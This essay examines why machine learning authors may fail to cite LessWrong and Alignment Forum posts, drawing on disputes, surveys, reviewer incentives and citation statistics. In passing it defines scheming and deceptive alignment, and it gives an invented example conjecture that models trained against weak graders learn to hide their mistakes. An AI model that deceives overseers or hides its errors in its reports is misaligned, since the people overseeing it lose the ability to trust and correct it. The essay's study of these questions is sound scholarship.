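Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an alignment researcher at MIT, gives the most detailed account of keeping a distance from the rationalist and effective altruist communities. As a graduate student at CHAI, he published a 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) with colleagues including Stuart Russell, CHAI's founder. In CIRL, a person and a robot work towards the same goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to learn it from what the person does.

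Hadfield-Menell meant CIRL as a language for stating alignment problems precisely, but by his account, people from LessWrong took it as a claim to have solved alignment. He said that for ten years they came up to him at his lab, workshops and conferences to explain that it wasn't a solution, though he had never thought it was. He said this was part of why he had kept his distance from the community, although he worked on similar problems and collaborated with some of its members. He guessed that at least four out of five professionally trained researchers who tried to engage with LessWrong had a similar experience.

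Hadfield-Menell described all this on Twitter over several days, probably in 2025, since another participant referred to the roughly two years since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. He began with an economist who had posted about alignment on LessWrong. Commenters attacked the assumptions of the economist's theory and ignored what followed from them, and as far as he knew, the economist never worked on alignment again. He wouldn't identify the economist, so nobody could check the story. Someone who leaves the field writes no alignment papers, so such departures don't cause missing citations.

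Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the site had over 100 posts and at least 500 comments on CIRL, and that he had spent more than 50 hours on the idea himself. He wished the community had engaged with it less. He couldn't find any comments on it by Hadfield-Menell on LessWrong. He thought people were responding to Russell, who was much better known and had talked about CIRL as though it solved large parts of the problem. Hadfield-Menell agreed that he had never posted on the site. He said he had seen how its leading figures treated academics, and that critics should have judged the paper by what it claimed.

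Lawrence Chan, a former doctoral student at CHAI, partly supported each of them. He confirmed that Hadfield-Menell had explained the intended meaning to him several times, starting in about 2017, and regretted never having written it up. He agreed that LessWrong had discussed CIRL a lot, but "not super well/charitably", and guessed that the median commenter hadn't read the paper. But he also said that many academics had made the same mistake, which undercuts Hadfield-Menell's claim that researchers outside LessWrong had no trouble with the idea. Some follow-up papers treated CIRL as an algorithm, and Chan thought embarrassingly few peer reviewers understood the difference.

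Jan Kulveit and Andrew Critch, two other alignment researchers, described similar frustrations but hadn't given up on LessWrong, and Critch thought it had become less unwelcoming since GPT-4. Kulveit suggested that people use "LessWrong" to mean different groups: its many active users, whose beliefs are diverse, an older core around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and a "mob" that defers to that core. Hadfield-Menell replied that he, too, had found the active users pretty good. A researcher who dislikes the core may therefore not object to citing everyone else.

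### What Hadfield-Menell said about citing

Late in the exchange, Hadfield-Menell said that the community's behaviour affects "how much I cite LW", and whether and how he recommends that his students engage with the site. This is the closest any academic has come on record to saying that distance from the community reduces citations. The statement is first-hand, and he had no obvious reason to invent it.

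Still, he did not say that he had left out a source he had used. He may cite LessWrong less because he reads it less or has a lower opinion of its posts. His complaint was about how people had treated him, and he didn't mention worrying about how a citation would look. The remark about students may matter more in the long run, because a student whose adviser never mentions the forum may not learn that a relevant post exists and would then omit it unintentionally.

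Hadfield-Menell also said the wider machine learning community had given his work a shallow reception because it "dared to cite Bostrom" and took seriously the ideas of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI. He can't know for certain why other researchers gave it little attention. But an author who believed this would expect such citations to hurt the reception of his work, and Hadfield-Menell had included them anyway.

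Another participant, Arun Jose, complained that academics who enter alignment often skip even the most basic literature review. Hadfield-Menell, who said he had read the literature closely between 2014 and 2016, agreed that many newcomers weren't doing their homework. So even a prominent critic of LessWrong attributed newcomers' omissions to carelessness, and neither he nor Jose mentioned reputation.

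### What other academics say about the community

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compared the suspicion to how you feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger wrote on LessWrong that some of the site's claims lead machine learning researchers to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", a popular name for the stage at which people know little but feel sure of a lot.

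Both researchers give informed descriptions of a general attitude, but neither was talking about reference lists, and "fringe" described a subject rather than a website. Suspicion in the field also doesn't stop every researcher from engaging with the forums. Krueger posts on LessWrong, and Saphra co-wrote the paper that credits the logit lens to a pseudonymous forum user.

Alignment has since become respectable. Saphra called safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and Transformer reports that applications to MATS, the training programme, rose about twentyfold in three years. If embarrassment about the subject had been a major cause of missing citations, newer papers should credit forum posts more often. The 2026 papers on convergent representations still didn't credit Wentworth. This is only slight evidence against embarrassment as the explanation there,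 because the forum can still be disreputable even if the subject is respectable, and because the Platonic name gives later authors another reason to cite Huh and colleagues and no one earlier.

### Which safety texts do machine learning researchers like?

A small pilot study asked machine learning researchers what they thought of eight short essays and talks about AI safety. The organisers randomly selected authors from the 2021 editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Between 28 and 30 of them rated each piece from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

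Participants preferred Jacob Steinhardt's series "More Is Different for AI", followed by pieces by Vael Gates and Sam Bowman, and then ones by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. They ranked Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard and Joe Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI last, although effective altruists tend to like both. In their comments, participants said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear or existential risk.

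The organisers concluded that the field needed more material by machine learning researchers for machine learning researchers. A commenter suggested that participants may have disliked the message rather than its presentation, since the better-liked pieces were also less insistent about existential risk. The agreement ratings fit this explanation, because Cotra and Carlsmith came last there too, but people may also rate a piece as less convincing because they found it tedious. Dislike of effective altruism could have produced the same ranking, since Cotra and Carlsmith both worked for Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to the movement.

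The study can't separate these explanations, because style, message and author varied together. The same people also went through all eight pieces in a fixed order, so an early piece could have influenced their view of a later one. A better design would give two groups the same argument, one in forum style and the other in the style of a machine learning paper, and show the author's affiliation to half of each group.

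Researchers who dislike the presentation might still cite a technical version of the same idea, while those who reject the message might think it irrelevant in any form. Only a reaction to the affiliation would support the explanation that authors avoid the community. Even then, the participants only rated what they read, and nobody asked them whether they would cite it.

### Objections of principle

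Some people who keep their distance object to the community's reasoning. Krueger argued that LessWrong has historically endorsed arguments that fail because they depend on unstated assumptions, such as that AI systems will be "rational agents". He wrote that people who argue about "optimization" without formal definitions or detailed experiments won't be very clear about what they mean. Hadfield-Menell similarly complained that the community treated the perfect rationality of advanced AI as non-negotiable. One forum user replied to Krueger that clarity and rigour are different. Another also wanted more rigour, but thought computer science was too dismissive of speculative and conceptual work.

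Critics also worry about groupthink. Transformer, whose main funder is the effective altruist grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), quotes a paper about "scheming", meaning an AI system secretly pursuing its own goals. The critics who wrote it say that most papers claiming to find such behaviour come from a small set of overlapping authors in a tight-knit community, who may read too much into their results. A reader replied under Transformer's article that most MATS scholars publish at the main conferences, and that MATS sponsors NeurIPS. If so, the community is less closed than the article suggests, though the reader gave no numbers. Habryka defended LessWrong by saying that anyone can post there and read every comment, while an outsider may need months to learn an academic field's norms before publishing in it.

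Authors who suspect groupthink can still cite forum posts. The critics of scheming research presumably had to name the papers they criticised, and authors can do the same with a badly argued post.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) makes a more systematic case about weak evidence. Ordinary AI researchers can accept a low failure rate, but alignment researchers have to show that certain failures won't happen at all, which takes stronger evidence. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study (in which outsiders try to make a system fail) of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly.

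The pilot covered only ten papers, and Navaie coded them alone. The statistical upper limit for the share with independent checks is about 28%, so such checks could be more common than the sample suggests, though they are probably not the norm. The pilot also had no comparison group of ordinary machine learning papers. More importantly, it examined papers, not forum posts. A researcher who avoided alignment work because of this result would have to avoid the papers too, so the result gives no reason to single out the forums.

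Other objections are moral or political. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres include rationalism and effective altruism in a group of ideologies that they trace to eugenics. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that web forums, career advice and prize competitions sustain a community that has fused its moral convictions with its claims to knowledge. Someone persuaded by either argument might refuse to cite the forums to avoid giving them prestige. Following Kulveit, one could reply that the forums' users are too varied to share the blame for one ideology. One could also reply that refusing to cite the forums mainly hurts readers, who lose the pointer to earlier work. The conferences' rules on crediting influences make no exception for sources the author disapproves of.

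Association with these communities can also help an author get funding. Coefficient Giving has granted more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI, including universities, according to Transformer. An academic seeking this money has a reason to show familiarity with the forums. Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who criticised the methods of research on existential risk, wrote that academics should never have to fear for their careers because they disagree with funders. The pressure on an author therefore depends on who will judge the work, since a conference reviewer may disapprove of a LessWrong link that a grantmaker would welcome.

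### Has anyone admitted it?

No machine learning author seems to have said publicly that they left out a forum post to protect their reputation, or that an adviser told them to. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. An author can easily say they hadn't seen a post, but admitting that they used it and hid it out of embarrassment would amount to confessing to plagiarism. An adviser would probably give such an instruction in a meeting or in a comment on a draft, which usually stay private.

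In January 2020 a blogger described the temptation to hide where an idea came from, especially if the source is "somehow embarrassing or delegitimized". A sceptical reader needs only the argument for the idea, the blogger wrote, not its source. This explains well how an author can argue honestly for an idea and still leave its source out of the reference list to mislead readers. But the blogger was writing about sources of knowledge in general, and didn't identify a paper or a forum post that anyone concealed.

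Others expect a stigma but don't say that they avoided the communities because of it. One Alignment Forum user predicted that researchers would react badly if told that to post on the AI safety forum, they first had to post on a rationality forum and hope for promotion. In *how to cite lesswrong as an academic source*, someone writing a dissertation, who thought it snobbish to dismiss LessWrong as just another website, asked for help with a paragraph to justify citing it. They also asked for mainstream sources that treated the site as important to alignment. The writer evidently saw the citation as a risk, since few authors would feel the need for such a paragraph before citing a conference paper, but still wanted to cite the posts.

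### Would they cite the same people on arXiv?

Many forum writers also publish on arXiv, so one could test for avoidance by comparing how often authors who have publicly criticised the rationalist or effective altruist communities cite forum writers' relevant arXiv papers with how often they cite the same writers' relevant posts. The test also needs a comparison group of authors with no known opinion about the communities, because nearly everyone probably cites posts less often than papers.

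These invented figures show the patterns to look for.

| Authors | Cite relevant arXiv papers by forum writers | Cite relevant posts by the same writers |
|---|---|---|
| No known opinion | 30% | 10% |
| Critics who avoid the site | 30% | 2% |
| Critics who avoid the people | 15% | 5% |

Critics of these communities who cite their members' papers as often as other researchers do can't be avoiding the people who wrote them. They may still avoid citing forum posts, since an arXiv reference doesn't show reviewers a connection to LessWrong. One forum user recommended moving posts to arXiv partly because an arXiv paper looks more credible in a submission to a machine learning conference.

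If critics of these communities cite both papers and posts by members half as often as other authors do, they may be avoiding the members, or they may have read less of their work. Looking only at critics who had discussed the work elsewhere would distinguish these explanations. Critics might also find the work less relevant, so it would help to check whether they cite other researchers' papers on the same topic.

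Nobody seems to have tested this. Navaie's paper offers one small data point, though it criticises the field's standards of evidence, not the communities. Navaie cites a 2019 arXiv paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues for the idea of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. Hubinger and colleagues also posted the paper on the Alignment Forum as a series, so Navaie is willing to cite forum writers when their work is on arXiv. But Navaie credits Bostrom, in works from 2011 and 2014, with first describing alignment as a preventive project separate from building more capable AI. Transformer traces modern alignment to Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI about a decade before the first of those works. Navaie may have preferred an academic source to an informal one. A wish to avoid effective altruism can't explain the choice, because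 Bostrom was one of the movement's main intellectual influences.

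## Does leaving out a post help a paper look new?

An author with nothing against the forums may still gain by leaving out a post, because a paper looks more original when readers don't know that someone had the idea first. Conference reviews show that this incentive exists, but they are much weaker evidence of whether authors act on it.

### How the incentive works

Machine learning conferences ask reviewers to judge originality. At ICLR 2022, three or four reviewers gave each paper one score for technical novelty and significance and another for empirical novelty and significance. *Automated Novelty Evaluation of Academic Paper* (2025), which analysed such reviews, treats a method as low in novelty if it repeats existing work or only extends it. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) reports that some ICLR 2025 reviewers compared each claimed contribution with earlier work, while others gave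 one overall judgement.

Similar earlier work can lower a paper's score, but only if the reviewer knows about it. *SC4ANM* (2025) points out that judgements of novelty rest mainly on what expert reviewers think. One ICLR 2026 reviewer, quoted in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), praised a paper as "the first work I have seen" to take its approach. Another marked a paper down for mostly combining existing components. The first reviewer claimed only not to have seen the approach before, which could be true even if the idea had been on LessWrong for years.

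Leaving the post out also carries little risk, since few reviewers in Foster and colleagues' survey penalised authors for omitting even a very relevant preprint. The risk is even lower once a conference has accepted the paper because, without an official process for corrections, someone who finds a missing citation can do little except write to the authors or complain in public. *Position* (2025) proposes creating such a process through a conference track for refutations and critiques.

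Whether omission pays depends on how many reviewers know the post. Let k be the share who know it. Let u be the points that such a reviewer deducts, on average, when the paper doesn't mention it. Let c be the points that an average reviewer deducts when the paper does. Leaving the post out then raises the expected score if

k × u < c

Suppose u is 1 point and c is 0.3 (both figures are invented). Leaving the post out then loses fewer points on average than citing it, as long as k, the share of reviewers who know the post, is below 30%. If k is 10%, a paper loses an average of 0.1 points per reviewer by leaving the post out and 0.3 by citing it. For most posts k is probably well below 30%, because few machine learning researchers seem to follow the forums.

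The incentive to leave out a post can affect authors even if they never consciously weigh it. Someone who would rather not find a competitor can stop searching early and then truthfully say they hadn't seen the post. Peer review could also favor missing citations even if every author is honest. If papers look more original when they don't mention earlier work, reviewers will accept more of them, and missing citations will be more common in published papers than in submitted ones. Both points are inferences.

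### When omission backfires

Conferences try to send papers to reviewers who know the subject, so a paper on deceptive alignment may well go to someone who reads the Alignment Forum. This means k can be much higher for the papers that most resemble forum posts. In the example above, an author who expects half the reviewers to know the post should cite it, even for selfish reasons alone.

Researchers could measure how often reviewers cite a forum post to dispute a paper's novelty. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) uses a language model to find ICLR reviews that dispute a paper's novelty by naming specific earlier work. The model also records whether the reviewer calls the paper a duplicate, a substantial overlap or a small step forward. A request to cite something doesn't count as a dispute. Counting the forum posts among the works that reviewers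 name would give a rough idea of the risk an author runs.

A missing citation can also start a public dispute. In *Strong Model Collapse*, an ICLR 2025 paper, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) reported that larger training sets can stop improving a model even if only one example in 1,000 is synthetic. In *Almost rejected ICLR paper for "citation omission"*, a user called root says every reviewer liked the paper, but the area chair, who oversees the reviewers and recommends a decision, wanted to reject it for not citing a Stanford doctoral student's 2024 paper. The authors protested, and ICLR overruled the area chair and made the paper a spotlight, which root describes as an honour for about the top 5% of submissions.

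By then the two sides were accusing each other of misconduct on social media. The student said the authors had knowingly ignored work that contradicted theirs. The authors replied that the student's paper defined model collapse differently and added little. This account is second-hand, and root gives the share of synthetic data as 1%, while the paper's abstract says one in 1,000, so other details may also be wrong. The dispute was also between academics, and the uncited work was an academic paper, not a forum post. If root is right, though, an area chair was prepared to reject a paper over one missing reference, but the conference was not. The quarrel also hurt the student, which may deter a forum writer with no university position from starting one.

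### Crediting a post and keeping the claim

Many authors could avoid the problem by claiming less. A paper that tests an idea from a forum post can still claim the test as new, and ICLR 2022 reviewers could reward the test through a separate score for empirical novelty.

Suppose that in 2024 a LessWrong user called Marlow argued that if you train a model against a weak grader, it will learn to hide mistakes it can't fix. Marlow and the rest of this example are invented. Two years later, a team runs experiments on the question. A version that leaves Marlow out might read:

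> We propose that models trained against weak graders learn to hide their mistakes. We are the first to study this phenomenon.

A version that gives credit might read:

> Marlow (2024) argued in a LessWrong post that training against a weak grader teaches a model to hide mistakes it cannot fix. The post gives an informal argument and no experiments. We measure hiding as the share of its known mistakes that a model leaves out of its report, and we track this share while training four models. To our knowledge, this is the first experimental test of the argument. We found the post after finishing our experiments.

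In the first version, the team claims the idea, so anyone who finds the post can show that the claim is false. In the second, the team claims the measure and the test, and the post doesn't undermine that claim. The post may even make the paper more interesting, since it contains a prediction that nobody had checked. By saying what the post lacks, the team also gives reviewers less reason to deduct points. If c falls from 0.3 to 0.05, leaving the post out helps only when fewer than 5% of reviewers know it.

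The last sentence of the credit says that the post didn't influence the work, so the team should include it only if that's true. A team that started from the post would instead write "We test a conjecture by Marlow (2024)." Either way, "to our knowledge" is honest only if the team has looked for other tests.

This works less well for some papers. If Marlow had already run a small experiment, the team could claim only a larger or better one. If the team's paper made an argument without experiments, crediting Marlow might leave the team with nothing to claim. The temptation to omit posts should therefore be strongest for position and theory papers. A study could check this by comparing how often these papers and experimental papers cite earlier forum posts with closely similar ideas.

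Wanting to look original is a poor explanation for why Huh and colleagues' paper on the Platonic representation hypothesis doesn't cite Wentworth. It was a position paper with measurements, so they could have credited Wentworth for the broad idea and kept the measurements as their own. They also cited Bansal and colleagues' "Anna Karenina scenario", which is closer to their claim than anything Wentworth wrote. If they had wanted to hide the closest earlier work, they would have dropped that reference first.

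### How much earlier work goes uncited anyway

Machine learning authors also leave plenty of academic work uncited, so an explanation specific to the forums has to account for more than missing citations in general. One LessWrong commenter, while advising alignment researchers to compare their work with earlier research, called the machine learning community "bad on this front".

Papers on reward models and papers on evaluation metrics rarely cite each other, although the two tools do almost the same job. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, and evaluation metrics score them to find out how good the model is. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, found that citations from one field to the other made up fewer than 10% of the papers cited. Gehrmann also notes that the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human preferences,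 cites no earlier research on training text generators by reinforcement learning.

This neglect can leave useful methods out of a comparison. One paper introducing a translation benchmark for reward models concluded that difficult cases called for more sophisticated methods, but it hadn't tested any existing translation metric. When Gehrmann tested a three-year-old metric on hard English-to-Chinese examples, it picked the better translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. It did far worse from Chinese to English (59% against 77%), so it wasn't a general replacement, but it should have been included in the comparison.

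Reward-modelling papers also cite newer work. Papers less than two years old received 62.2% of their citations, compared with 46.8% of the citations in papers on evaluation metrics. In 2025 papers, the average cited work was 3.6 years old for reward modelling and 5.0 for evaluation metrics. Gehrmann identified the fields by keywords and warns against taking the exact numbers in the citation analysis too literally. The data came from Semantic Scholar, which probably has no records for most forum posts, so they can't show how either field treats posts.

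The same trend appears across AI. In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) examined about 300,000 arXiv papers in 15 fields. Between 2013 and 2022, the average age of a reference fell from 10.9 to 7.6 years in machine learning and from 10.9 to 6.2 in language research. It barely changed, on average, in computer science fields outside AI.

### Why new references don't prove that authors hide old ones

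A fast-growing field has mostly new papers to cite. If the number of papers published each year grows at a constant rate g, the share of all earlier papers that are less than two years old is

1 − 1/(1 + g)²

Nguyen and Eger counted about 3,000 AI papers in 2013 and 37,626 in 2022, which is growth of roughly 32% a year. At that rate, about 43% of the literature is always less than two years old. The share would be 47% with growth of 37% a year, and 62% with growth of 63%. Those two shares match Gehrmann's figures for evaluation metrics and reward models, so authors in fields growing that fast would produce the same figures by picking references at random, without hiding anything. Nobody has measured the 37% and 63% rates, which are chosen to fit Gehrmann's figures, but Gehrmann does show that papers on reward models have multiplied quickly.

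Gehrmann takes the difference as a sign that reward modelling is moving fast and that new results soon make its benchmarks irrelevant. Nguyen and Eger likewise blame the pace of AI research rather than a bias against old work. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in a study also called *Citation Amnesia*, used a database of about 240 million papers from 20 fields and found that the shift towards newer references was strongest in language research and machine learning. But they controlled for the number of papers, and their results suggest that growth in that number doesn't directly drive the shift.

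Papers may cite little older work because methods go out of date, because researchers read mainly what colleagues share that week, or because authors leave out earlier work to make their own look new. The age of the references can't show whether an omission was strategic. It also can't show that authors neglected work they should have cited because, as *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) says, only expert judgement can determine which older papers were good and relevant enough.

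Authors cite recent papers most, which is also evidence against strategic omission. A rival paper from last spring threatens a claim to be first at least as much as one from 2012, so authors who wanted to look original would have at least as much reason to leave out the recent one.

### Do forum writers make their ideas easier to take?

David Krueger, the Montreal professor, once described on LessWrong a stylised version of several conversations with AI safety researchers outside academia. He urged them to publish at machine learning venues. They answered that they were too busy, didn't know how to write such papers, and already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. He concluded that funders should make funding conditional on work that academics could read. He also offered the cynical thought that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because anyone interested in the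 subject has to come and talk to them.

One commenter disagreed, arguing that not publishing does the opposite. The commenter warned that if you leave your ideas on LessWrong, people may steal them, and you will certainly get fewer citations and less recognition. The commenter gave no example of a theft, but the warning is plausible because an author who takes an idea from a post is less likely to meet a reviewer who recognises it.

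Another commenter defended forum writers' choices as reasonable given the effort that publishing takes. The commenter had worked on alignment full-time for two years without publishing a peer-reviewed paper about it, and had no immediate plans to. They argued that for some people and projects, getting results into conferences would cut the amount of research by half or more. In their view, a clear blog post could reach machine learning researchers in far less time, and good ideas would spread anyway through alignment researchers in computer science departments. The ideas may spread that way, but people who pass them on in conversation can easily forget who wrote them.

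A third commenter, who writes for both journals and forums, disagreed, arguing that writers who consider only the burden on themselves will publish too little, because most of the benefit goes to other people. The commenter also suspected that peer reviewers would quickly show that some forum work repeats research its authors didn't know about.

None of the three had data. They disagreed about what forum writers should do, and only the first touched on what readers do with the posts. Forum writers also have reasons to look original. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter complained that researchers could gain a lot of status in AI safety by publishing quickly, claiming large contributions and inventing "new cool terminology". New terms can also hide which ideas a post took from earlier papers.

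### Authors who heard about an earlier source

A refusal to add a citation is more revealing than an addition, but only two clear disputes are documented, and neither is about a forum post. In the dispute about model collapse, the authors defended their paper by arguing that the other work was different and weak. The second dispute is closer to a forum writer's situation because the earlier source was unreviewed.

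The July 2024 preprint *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* described a way for a language model to improve itself. The model answers questions, grades its answers, and then acts as a "meta-judge" that grades the grading. Training on the results makes it better at both answering and judging. A software developer complained online that their GitHub package already used meta-judges. The developer said the authors had learned of the package while they could still revise the preprint.

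The final version, which appeared in 2025, still calls the meta-judge a "novel mechanism" and includes no code package in its reference list. The authors had edited the section where a credit would have fitted, cutting a passage on scalable oversight and interpretability along with several of its references.

People who discussed the complaint online mostly sided with the authors. One said the package wasn't a source, so citing it would wrongly suggest that the authors had used it. Another dismissed the package as eight months old, with 19 stars (GitHub's version of likes) and no paper, and said the idea of judging the judges was older anyway. The developer answered that "novel" means nobody has published something before, not that it's new to the authors. The developer also wrote that they would have appreciated a citation but cared more about the false claim.

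The authors may have left out the citation because they believed that only papers belong in a reference list. That doesn't explain why they kept the word "novel", which they could have deleted without citing anyone. They may have thought that their method differed from the package, or that unpublished code doesn't count as earlier work. They may also have wanted to make the stronger claim. The only evidence that they knew about the package in time is the developer's word.

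The authors hardly needed to call their work new, because they had results. Four rounds of their training raised the model's score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, from 20.6% to 29.1%. One participant in the discussion had the impression that machine learning researchers commonly present work as new despite much earlier work, partly because they want to get into conferences and partly because nobody can keep up with all the papers.

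Anyone who finds their post uncited could learn more about why by asking the authors for two separate changes, a citation and a narrower novelty claim. If the authors object only to citing unreviewed work, they can still narrow the claim. It is harder to excuse authors who add the citation but still call the idea new without saying how theirs differs.
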